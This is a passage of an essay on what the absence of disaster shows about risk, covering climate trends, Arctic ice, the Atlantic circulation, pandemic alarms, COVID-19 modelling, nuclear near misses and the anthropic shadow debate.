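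Fifteen years is a short time to measure a slow trend. If temperatures vary randomly from year to year around a steady trend, with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of a trend measured over n years is roughly:

σ × √(12 ÷ n³)

Suppose that the true trend is 0.2 °C per decade and σ is 0.1 °C. Measured trends will then fall within these ranges 95% of the time:

| Length of record | Range of measured trends, per decade |
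|---|---|
| 10 years | About 0 to 0.4 °C |
| 15 years | 0.08 to 0.32 °C |
| 30 years | 0.16 to 0.24 °C |

Doubling the length of the record cuts the error by almost two thirds. The real ranges are somewhat wider, because warm years tend to come in groups.

The starting year also matters. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, made 1998 unusually hot. In the example, a first year 0.2 °C above the trend lowers the 15-year figure by 0.05 °C per decade. People who picked 1998 after seeing the data chose the year that made the slowdown look largest. Global temperatures have since risen to new records. Hausfather and colleagues applied the same caution to climate models, leaving the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main results because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

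The decline in Arctic sea ice has had a longer pause. *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant decline in September ice between 2005 and 2024. It also found that, averaged across climate models, nearly 20% of simulations of the same period had a pause at least as marked, even though greenhouse gases kept rising. The share in individual models ranged from none to about 40%. The two models that never produced such a pause were both unusually sensitive to greenhouse gases, so the pause is some evidence against those models.

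Those figures are also some evidence that the summer decline has ended. Suppose such a pause had a 90% chance of appearing if the decline had ended and a 20% chance if it had not. A reader who initially thought there was a 5% chance that the decline had ended should then raise that to 19%. England and colleagues expect the decline to resume, but they estimate an almost even chance that the pause will last another five years.

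Such a pause has already ended for winter ice. Its 20-year decline had also stopped being statistically significant by the early 2020s, but after two exceptionally low winters, Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, found that it was significant again. The September minimum is still flat. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, suggests that this is partly because the ice that now survives the summer lies mostly north of 76°N, where strong sunshine lasts for a much shorter time. The ice that was easiest to melt went first, and a curve fitted to the earlier losses could not take that into account.

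### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm water north. The water cools, sinks and returns south at depth, and the heat it releases keeps north-western Europe mild. Warmer water and fresh meltwater sink less easily, so global warming weakens the circulation. A weaker circulation also brings less salt north, which makes the water there even lighter. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in a simple model that a system like this could have two stable states and switch between them.

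*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop at which 61 specialists broadly agreed that warming will weaken the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). They did not agree on whether it has already weakened, or whether realistic warming could push it past a tipping point.

In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100. *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* (Keating, 2026) describes later studies. One from 2025 projected a weakening of 18% to 43% by 2100, even with very high emissions, and found a collapse this century unlikely. Another ran the models past 2100, where most runs stop, and projected an eventual shutdown in 25% of low-emission runs and 67% of very-high-emission runs. These shares of model runs would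 be real-world probabilities only if the models represented the ocean well, and the models leave out important processes such as the melting of Greenland's ice.

In April 2026 a study that gave more weight to the models that best fit ocean measurements projected that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) would weaken by about 51% by 2100 with moderate emissions, compared with about 32% in the ordinary average across models. Some journalists reported the result as a 50% chance of collapse. *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2026) traces this confusion to a separate remark by the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, who put the chance of a shutdown above 50%. The study did not estimate the chance of a collapse, and the weakening it projected by 2100 falls short of one.

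People have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, and it has not collapsed in that time. Keating cites one study that puts the threshold for collapse at about 2.5 °C of warming and an older one that put it at 4 °C. The world has so far warmed by roughly 1.4 °C, so the lack of a collapse barely helps to choose between the two estimates, or between either of them and no threshold at all.

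The AMOC's survival so far may not even rule out a tipping point below today's temperature. In recent simulations, the circulation can take a century or more to finish collapsing after it passes its tipping point. René van Westen, who worked on two of the studies, says that a simulated AMOC can still be flowing at 12 million cubic metres a second in 2100 when its collapse is already under way. Researchers often count it as collapsed only below 6 million, and it averaged about 17 million between 2004 and 2020. There may also be no single critical temperature. *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean Collapse* (SciTechDaily, 2026) describes research that suggests the speed of warming matters too. If so, surviving slow warming to a given temperature does not show that the circulation would survive a faster rise to the same temperature.

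Precursors might tell us more than the absence of a collapse, but those tried so far are disputed. A 2023 study used statistical warning signs in sea temperatures to predict a collapse between 2037 and 2109. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that such statistics are not yet reliable enough for the real ocean, and worried about false alarms. The circulation's measured strength has fallen by about 1 million cubic metres a second per decade since 2004, close to the rate that models project for this century. Natural variation could also have caused this decline, and one analysis cited by Keating estimates that it will take until at least 2033 to tell whether it did. The study that continued the models beyond 2100 found a more specific sign. In its simulations, deep mixing in the North Atlantic collapsed around the middle of this century, long before the circulation shut down.

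Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a collapse. When a 2025 study of 34 models concluded that a collapse was unlikely this century, RealClimate (2025) objected that earlier papers had called the same results a collapse. In those simulations, the deep circulation stops while winds keep a weak, shallow flow going, and the effect on the climate is the same whether or not researchers call this a collapse.

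## Pandemics: false alarms before a real one

Health officials warned of a deadly influenza pandemic in 1976, 2005 and 2009. No such pandemic followed the first two warnings, and the 2009 pandemic turned out to be mild. Then in 2020 COVID-19, a disease caused by a coronavirus rather than an influenza virus, killed millions of people.

Unlike global warming, which builds up gradually, a severe pandemic is a rare event that could start in any year, so most years will pass without one even if the danger is real. Warnings about particular viruses are narrower claims, and several in a row can be wrong without the general danger being any smaller.

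### Three alarms

In early 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, and decided to vaccinate the whole country. By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and nobody had found the virus spreading, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Doctors had also reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the excess at about ten cases per million vaccinations, or at least 400 cases in total.

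*Reflections* argues that the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed this risk if swine flu had been spreading. That is probably right, but it does not excuse everything the officials did. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the US government, criticised them for not planning what evidence would make them reconsider. Each month without a second outbreak was evidence against this particular threat, and the government could have stored the vaccine until the virus reappeared.

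In September 2005, when the H5N1 bird flu virus was killing poultry across Asia and had infected some people, the UN appointed David Nabarro to coordinate its work on the disease. He told reporters that a pandemic could kill 5 million to 150 million people, and many newspapers quoted the top figure. The next day the World Health Organization (WHO) distanced itself from that figure and gave a range of 2 million to 7.4 million deaths (The Irish Times, *WHO dismisses claim flu pandemic could kill 150m*). Its spokesman admitted that "you could pick almost any number" (News On 6, *U.N. health agency*, 2005). Scientists' predictions ranged from under 2 million to 360 million (Fox News, *WHO allays bird flu fears revising epidemic predictions*).

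All these figures applied only if a pandemic happened, so its absence did not test them. Nabarro had also said that preparation over the following few months would help determine whether the toll was nearer 5 million or 150 million, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by UN System Senior Coordinator for Avian, Human Influenza* (2005).

The 2009 alarm was different because a pandemic did arrive. A new H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world within months, and WHO declared a pandemic in June. The virus killed far fewer people than officials had feared. Politicians at the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating, and journalists reported that some of its advisers had ties to drug companies. Critics also noticed that WHO had recently removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths" from a description of pandemics on its website. A review committee chaired by Fineberg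 found no evidence of wrongdoing. WHO's alert levels depended on how far a virus had spread, not on how ill it made people, so the declaration was correct by WHO's rules. But many people understandably took it as a forecast of mass death.

### How often to expect a severe pandemic

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, analysed 395 epidemics from between 1600 and 1945. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. Among the more intense epidemics, one that is ten times as intense is still about a fifth as likely, so extreme epidemics are less rare than people often assume. They estimated today's risk by combining this pattern with the number of epidemics that broke out between 2000 and 2019.

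| Event at least as intense as | Deaths per year per 1,000 people | Average wait | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 0.33 | 59 years | 1.7% |
| COVID-19 if nobody had acted | 2.63 | 209 years | 0.5% |
| The 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years | 0.25% |

The second row assumes that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without countermeasures, as models suggested for some countries. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because the team left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. So even the base rate depends on an estimate of what would have happened without countermeasures. The paper's headline figure, a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime, comes from the second row. The first row would give 82%.

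These estimates are less certain than they look. For the first row, Marani and colleagues give a range of only 55 to 64 years, but they assume that the mix of mild and severe epidemics has not changed since 1945, despite antibiotics and intensive care. They also think the yearly risk could triple in the coming decades as environmental change brings people into contact with more animal diseases. A history of natural epidemics also can't show how likely a deliberate release of a pathogen is.

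If the chance of a severe pandemic is 2% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A sceptic who puts the yearly risk at 0.2% would have given those ten years a 98% chance, so ten quiet years are very weak evidence against the 2% estimate. It would take about 127 quiet years to produce a likelihood ratio of ten to one in the sceptic's favour, while a single year with a pandemic would produce the same ratio in favour of the 2% estimate.

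No fast-moving pandemic as severe as COVID-19 began in the 44 years from 1976 to 2019. (HIV/AIDS killed tens of millions, but over decades, and Marani and colleagues exclude it because it is still active.) If the chance of such a pandemic was 2% a year, a gap that long had a 41% chance of occurring. If it was 10% a year, the gap had only a 1% chance. The quiet decades were therefore good evidence against the view that a severe pandemic was likely in any given decade, but not against the view that one or two would occur each century.

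If the risk of a pandemic was the same each year, the long wait since 1918 did not make one more likely. Health experts nevertheless agreed that one was overdue, according to the UN's summary of Nabarro's press conference. A rising risk could justify more worry, but only because of whatever was raising it, such as crowded poultry farms.

### This virus or some virus

At the same press conference, Nabarro said he was "certain" that there would be another influenza pandemic "sometime", and he thought it very likely that the bird flu virus would jump into the human population. A year in which neither happened counted against the second claim, at least as a prediction about the near future, but hardly against the first, which had no date.

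| Alarm | Specific claim | What happened | Bearing on the general claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | The Fort Dix virus would cause a pandemic | It stopped spreading | One more year without a severe pandemic, so almost none |
| 2005 | H5N1 would cause a pandemic | It had not by early December 2026 | A different influenza virus caused one in 2009 |
| 2009 | The new H1N1 virus would kill on a vast scale | It spread widely but was mild | Showed that new influenza viruses still cause pandemics, but not that the next would be severe |

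If each of three viruses has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there is an 86% chance that none of them will. Officials who act whenever the chance reaches 5% should expect up to 19 false alarms for each real one, which may be sensible if the precautions are not too burdensome. But if they announce an 80% chance each time, the probability of three false alarms in a row is under 1%. If that happened, people should conclude that the officials can't tell which viruses are dangerous. They would have reason to distrust the next specific warning, but little evidence about how often pandemics occur.

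COVID-19 fulfilled the broad prediction that some severe pandemic would come, but not the earlier specific forecasts. Strictly speaking, it did not fulfil even Nabarro's general claim, because it wasn't influenza.

The H5N1 pandemic warned of in 2005 could still happen. Herriman's *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 1,005 human H5N1 infections between January 2003 and October 2026. In the United States the virus has spread to dairy cattle, and officials reported 76 human cases of H5 bird flu between April 2024 and late November 2026, 46 of them in people exposed to dairy cattle, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), which reprints a bulletin from the European disease agency. Five of the 76 cases came in October and November 2026. One, a farm worker in Washington State, died, the first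 reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). In early December Oregon was testing another suspected case, linked to poultry (Avian Flu Diary's *Oregon*, 2026). The American health agency CDC had found no spread between people in the United States and still rated the risk to the general public as low (*H5 Bird Flu Update*, 2026).

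Each human infection gives the virus a chance to adapt to people, so the number of infections measures exposure better than the number of years. If all 1,005 infections had been independent and equally dangerous, the rule of three would put the chance of a pandemic at no more than about 0.3% per infection, and lower if doctors missed many mild cases. But influenza viruses keep changing, and infections from Asian poultry in 2005 may be a poor guide to a strain that has adapted to American cows.

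The missing precursor is sustained spread from person to person. Its absence is reassuring for now, but Nabarro expected only a few weeks between the discovery of such spread and a pandemic. To assess the risk for next year, researchers have to study the virus itself, for example by checking whether its mutations help it infect human cells.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Many officials worry that every false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next warning. Most of the research on this concerns weather. Tornado warnings are useful to study because they are frequent and about 75% of those in the United States are false alarms.

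*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false alarms were more common. *Cry Wolf Effect?* surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter, and that residents had a poor idea of the rate. Casualties are the better measure, since people may misreport what they did, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect survival. It is also hard to see how the rate could change people's behaviour if they don't know roughly what it is.

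Experiments can remove those differences between places. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington found that false alarms did make people less willing to follow weather warnings, according to PreventionWeb. They also found that people had more trust in warnings that included a probability, and followed them more (Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015)). This makes sense, because someone who hears "30% chance of ice" and then sees a dry road has no reason to feel misled.

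The cry-wolf effect therefore seems real in some settings, but its size is uncertain, and it may not apply to pandemics. People in one county may hear dozens of tornado warnings, whereas most adults in 2020 had lived through no more than two or three influenza alarms. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, since nearly every country received the same warnings from WHO.

The 1976 programme had a lasting effect, though more because of the vaccine than the warning. When another swine flu vaccine arrived in 2009, public concern about its safety led health agencies to set up systems to watch for side effects, according to *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events*. The failure in 1976 thus seems to have improved the response in 2009. There is no good evidence on whether the mild pandemic of 2009 made governments slower to act in early 2020.

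### Half a million deaths, if nobody did anything

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published the best-known forecast of the COVID-19 pandemic, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). *Report 9* simulated how the virus would spread between people in homes, schools, workplaces and the wider community, assuming that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infections would be fatal. The model projected that, if nothing changed, 81% of the population would catch the virus and 510,000 people would die in Great Britain. Applying the 0.9% fatality rate to 81% of about 65 million people gives around 470,000 deaths.

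The report projected very different numbers of deaths under other conditions:

| Condition | Projected deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| The sick isolate, their households quarantine and over-70s limit contact, for a few months | About 250,000 |
| The sick isolate and their households quarantine; everyone limits contact, and schools close, whenever intensive care cases rise | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years |

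Ferguson and colleagues described the first condition as the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". They expected people to protect themselves even without orders, so they never predicted 510,000 deaths. The condition was false almost at once, because the British government told people to avoid social contact on the day the report came out and imposed a lockdown a week later.

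On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some commentators took this as a retraction of the projected half million. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, reviewed the original news story and found that his lower figure was for a country with restrictions in force and more hospital capacity. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* claims that the report predicted 510,000 deaths by mid-April. The report said that hospitals could run out of intensive care beds in April, but that daily deaths would peak after about three months.

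The 20,000 forecast deserves more criticism than the 510,000 figure that some people mock. It assumed restrictions, and Britain had them, so events did test it. It was far too low. England alone had recorded 45,130 deaths by 1 June, according to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The same study estimates that acting one week earlier would have prevented about three quarters of them. Infections were growing so fast that a small error about the state of the epidemic in March led to a large error in the forecast death toll.

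Researchers can't check the projection of 510,000 deaths directly, but they can check its inputs, as they did with Hansen's climate projections. Later work on Europe estimated that each case initially infected about 3.8 people, well above the 2.4 the report had assumed, so the report was not alarmist on that point. Its weakest assumption was that people would carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands died, which the report itself called unlikely.

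### How many deaths did people prevent?

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, studied the effect of the restrictions in 11 countries. They used a model to work backwards from recorded deaths to infections weeks earlier, and from these to the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. They estimated that this number had fallen by 82%, to below 1. When they ran the model again without that fall, it gave 3.1 million more deaths by 4 May 2020, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million.

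The team called the scenario without restrictions "illustrative only". The scenario leaves out voluntary caution, which makes the estimate of lives saved too high, and the extra deaths in overwhelmed hospitals, which makes it too low. Johns Hopkins' review *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* judged the study's estimates credible.

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) raised one of several objections in a commentary that shares the title of Flaxman and colleagues' paper, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They pointed out that the reproduction number falls in any epidemic as the virus runs out of people to infect. This is true, but Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of people had caught the virus by May. If everyone is equally easy to infect, that lowers the reproduction number by about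 4%, far less than 82%.

The objection is stronger if people differ greatly in how easily they catch and spread the virus, because an epidemic then slows once the most exposed people have been infected. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, which argues against lockdowns, cites a re-analysis by Colombo and colleagues that allowed for such differences. The re-analysis estimated that 132,400 lives were saved, about a twenty-third of the original estimate. But if the epidemic had been close to ending on its own in May 2020, many of the same countries should not have had large second waves that winter. New variants and colder weather explain some of that, but probably not enough for the lower figure to be right.

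Sweden is harder to reconcile with the claim that lockdowns in particular saved those lives. It was the only one of the 11 countries that didn't lock down, yet its reproduction number also fell below 1. In the model, most of the Swedish fall came from a ban on public events, which had almost no effect in the other ten countries. Critics who reran the code concluded that the model tends to assign the largest effect to whichever measure came last. Governments introduced their measures within days of one another, so their separate effects can't be estimated from the data. The critics accepted that the measures as a whole had slowed the virus.

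Pawson (2020) argues more generally in *The coronavirus response* that the curve showing an epidemic with countermeasures is as hypothetical as the one without them, because modellers draw it by guessing how many people will comply. This objection applies to *Report 9*, which predates the lockdown. It applies less to Flaxman and colleagues, who fitted their model to deaths that had already happened, so only their epidemic without restrictions was hypothetical.

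It is therefore much clearer that people prevented a great many deaths by keeping apart than that government orders made them do it. Either orders or voluntary caution would explain why Britain did not suffer the projected 510,000 deaths, since the projection assumed neither. A government deciding whether to impose a lockdown in the next pandemic needs to know how much each contributed, but it can't learn that from the deaths of spring 2020.

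## Nuclear war: evidence seen only by survivors

Historians can estimate how often to expect a pandemic by counting past ones, but they have no comparable record of nuclear wars. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any, and by early December 2026 nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war again, though many well-informed people had expected someone to. Yet the world came close to nuclear war more than once in those 81 years, and a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to observe it.

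### Forecasts of a certain war

Shortly after the Second World War, the American diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 Morgenthau predicted an unavoidable nuclear war because he thought the international system "simply too unstable to survive for long". Three years later Jonathan Schell's best-seller *The Fate of the Earth* told readers that people would soon have to choose between getting rid of nuclear weapons and destroying themselves, but they have done neither.

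Some forecasts concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, a possible precursor of war. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* cites a prediction by the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow that 12 countries would be able to make the material for bombs by 1965. Only five had tested a bomb by the end of that year, though a country can make the material without testing a bomb. It also reports an expert view that China would probably hold its first test between late 1962 and early 1964. China held the test in October 1964, so that forecast was wrong by only months.

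Mueller concludes from the failed predictions of war that Morgenthau's system was "quite stable". The Cold War ended, and governments settled its worst disputes, including the division of Germany and the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe, with almost no fighting. In his account, the alarmists then moved on to Japan, China, terrorism and finally AI. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) similarly lists nuclear war first among predicted ends of civilisation, followed by pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

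One of Mueller's examples of a false alarm is the warning, made by a British prime minister and many others after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. It didn't, and armies hardly used the chemical weapons that people had feared. But that war killed tens of millions of people, so it is odd to call the warning a false alarm.

Mueller also offers two explanations for the peace that are hard to combine, though the absence of war fits either one. One is that the system was stable, and the other, which he takes from a *New York Times* editorial, is that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." Morgenthau misjudged the danger if the system was stable. But if people restrained the weapons, the danger may have been as great as he thought, and the mistake was to say that nobody could do anything about it.

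### What 81 years can show

The rule of three puts the upper limit for the yearly risk of a nuclear attack at 3 ÷ 81, or about 3.7%. To see what the record does below that limit, suppose a reader in 1945 gave equal credit to four possible levels of risk:

| Yearly risk of a nuclear attack | Chance of 81 quiet years | Belief in 1945 | Belief now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 25% | 64% |
| 1% | 44% | 25% | 31% |
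| 3% | 8% | 25% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 25% | 0.01% |

The reader can all but rule out 10% and has good reason to doubt 3%, but 1% is still quite credible. The risk for next year, averaged over the four levels, has fallen from 3.5% to about 0.5%. If the true level never changes, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next 81 years is still 27%.

Morgenthau's forecast does much worse. Suppose he would have given war a 95% chance of coming within twenty years. That is about 14% a year, which implies less than one chance in a thousand of getting from 1979 to 2026 without a war.

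These calculations assume the same risk every year, although the risk in 1946, when only one country had the bomb, was plainly different from the risk in 1962. If the danger comes mainly from crises, it is better to measure exposure in crises than in years, and there have been far fewer crises. Suppose the world has got through ten crises as dangerous as the one over Cuba without nuclear war. By the same 95% standard, that record rules out only an average chance of war above 26% per crisis.

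### Luck or working safeguards

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In November 1983 NATO's Able Archer exercise rehearsed a nuclear war so realistically that some Soviet officials may have feared a real attack, though historians disagree about how seriously they took it. *Introduction*, which opens a 2023 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on close calls, discusses Able Archer alongside the 32 accidents that the Pentagon officially calls "Broken Arrows", in which the US military lost, dropped or otherwise mishandled nuclear weapons.

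In one of these, a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. Dan Drollette, the journal's executive editor, recounts that one bomb came down by parachute and caught in a tree, while the other sank under almost 20 feet of mud. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Pentagon officials two years later that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

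McNamara attributed this to chance. Someone who trusts the safeguards could instead say that the bombs in the crash didn't explode because engineers had designed them not to explode by accident. Either explanation could be right about a single accident, because a safeguard that works nine times in ten usually produces the same result as one that works every time. The number of accidents helps to distinguish between them. If each of the 32 accidents had a 10% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there was only a 3% chance that none would. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of no explosion rises to 72%. So the weapons were probably less fragile than the 10% figure implies, unless most of the accidents could never have set off a bomb.

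The official count of nuclear accidents may be too low. In Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote a book about nuclear accidents, maintains that the Pentagon's list contains errors and omits important events. Extra accidents show that accidents happen more often, but since none of them caused a nuclear explosion either, they also show that each one is less dangerous than it seemed. A higher count is therefore not in itself a reason to worry more, though people usually take it as one. A reader's estimate of the risk should rise if an accident came closer to disaster than people had thought possible.

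Other countries have disclosed much less, so a lack of reported accidents there is poor evidence that their safeguards work. The London think tank Chatham House observes that governments often play down the seriousness of such accidents, and that secrecy prevents organisations from learning from them. The US Air Force did change its procedures after it mishandled six nuclear warheads in 2007, and it began to put placards on stored nuclear weapons.

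Thirty-two accidents with American bombs are evidence about wiring and handling, which affect the risk of an accidental explosion. They provide little evidence about the risk of war, which also depends on what a president would do on hearing that missiles were on their way. Evidence about that comes from only a few cases, such as 1962 and 1983, and the participants did not all agree on how close they had come to war.

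### How people read near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. They judged the manager by the outcome, even though it was partly due to chance.

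In a second set of studies, people who had information about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether the near miss had convinced people that failure was less likely than they had thought, which could excuse the choice. They found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) trace the mistake to how people see a near miss. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time, while those who see it as a disaster that almost occurred tend to be more careful.

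Someone who finds 1962 reassuring is not necessarily making this mistake. The researchers define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster and, by chance, did not, so its good outcome is no reason for comfort. But people disagree about whether chance explains the good outcomes in the nuclear cases. The experiments don't show that the nuclear safeguards were unreliable, only that a feeling of safety after a near miss is.

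It is also easy to give near misses too much weight. Tinsley writes that many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses from which nobody learned, but that doesn't mean most near misses lead to disasters. If 1,000 near misses led to ten disasters, all ten would have had a warning, but 99% of the near misses would not have led to a disaster.

### The anthropic shadow

People can estimate how often most harms occur by looking at the past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this fails for the worst ones. Nobody can find in their own past a disaster that killed everyone, so the record contains only disasters that somebody survived. They call the missing part the anthropic shadow ("anthropic" because it concerns what human observers can see), and they think it makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are.

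Their simplest model has two numbers. P is the chance that a disaster occurs in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have people, the share with a disaster in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

They take the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years and a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have the eruption, and 50 of those have survivors. Adding the 500 worlds with no eruption makes 550 inhabited worlds, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, 5.5 times as high.

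The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues say that "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They apply this to a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. The physicists Hut and Rees noted that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any collider can reach, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the Earth's survival is not evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed.

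### Is survival itself evidence?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this argument leaves out part of the evidence. He accepts that survivors of a given level of danger will tend to see fewer disasters than that level would suggest. But their survival is also evidence of a low level of danger. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so over a long record the observed frequency of disasters is a good guide to the true one.

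A made-up example shows why. There are 1,000 violent worlds, each with a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 calm ones, each with a 10% chance. As before, one eruption in ten leaves survivors.

| What happened | Violent worlds | Calm worlds |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption without survivors | 450 | 90 |

People who find no eruption in their past live in one of the 1,400 worlds in the first row, so there is a 36% chance that their world is violent. An astronomer who watched from a safe distance and saw no eruption would get the same figure. Neither calculation uses the bottom row, which contains worlds that only the astronomer could have seen.

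Now suppose the inhabitants take their survival for granted and start from even odds that their world is violent. They reason that 91% of inhabited violent worlds have had no eruption, against 99% of inhabited calm ones, so a clean record lowers the probability that their world is violent only to 48%. They overlook the fact that there are 910 inhabited calm worlds and only 550 inhabited violent ones. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, the same error as interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

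Thomas illustrates the disagreement with a comparison to diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher picked only people who were still alive. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be impressive. Those who believe in the shadow treat humanity like the first group, but Thomas thinks nobody picked us for having survived.

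Thomas supports this with an example of two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no danger. Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, but Jack could not. Suppose, though, that both know the full history of both planets. Then Jack knows only one thing that Jill doesn't, "I am Jack", and Thomas sees no reason why that should be more likely if eruptions are common than if they are rare. So if Jill can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, Jack can too.

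Thomas expects resistance on a more technical point. Someone who had no idea which person they were would have a 1 in 10 chance of being Jack in a world of ten people, and a 1 in 100 chance in a world of a hundred. Learning "I am Jack" would therefore be evidence for the smaller world. So if a disaster affects how many people ever live, a person generally can't match their beliefs to its known chance both before and after learning who they are. Thomas chooses to match them afterwards, because otherwise the odds of an ordinary coin toss would depend on how many people might be born as a result. That seems the better choice, but philosophers still argue about related puzzles, which data about volcanoes can't settle.

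The idea of the shadow still has supporters. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* presents the bias as a fact, and a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall tried to correct for it when estimating the natural risk of human extinction. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years. By Thomas's account of their figures, this favours a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by a factor of about a million. Their correction could remove that evidence entirely if observers need 200,000 years to develop, whereas Thomas's analysis leaves it intact. Thomas has the stronger case on the arithmetic, because anyone who treats survival as background has to explain why it isn't evidence, and it isn't enough to say that nobody could have observed the alternative.

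### Whether nuclear war is in the shadow at all

The dispute matters only for harms that would leave no observers. Failing computers, a thinner ozone layer, a warmer climate and COVID-19 all left, or would have left, plenty of observers. The clearest candidates for the shadow are a natural disaster that killed everyone and the collapse of the quantum vacuum, which would destroy the Earth. An AI takeover that killed everyone would be another.

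A nuclear war need not cause human extinction. Schell, as The New York Review of Books quotes him, held that people must deal with nuclear weapons "as though we knew for a certainty" that using them would end the species. That is advice about how to act under uncertainty, and it doesn't make extinction the likely result. More than two billion people were still alive after the attacks of 1945. Suppose that nuclear war has a 1% chance of starting each year, or 56% over 81 years, and that humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving it. Even on the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, the record would then understate the probability of war by a factor of only 1.05, compared with 5.5 in their volcano example.

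Ćirković and colleagues suggest extrapolating from smaller craters to estimate the risk from asteroids. Forecasters can use a similar method for the small share of nuclear wars that might kill everyone, because such a war would probably begin in much the same way as one that left billions alive, with a crisis, an accident or a false alarm. If most nuclear wars would leave survivors, the absence of such wars since 1945 also limits how likely a war without survivors can be, whether or not Thomas is right.

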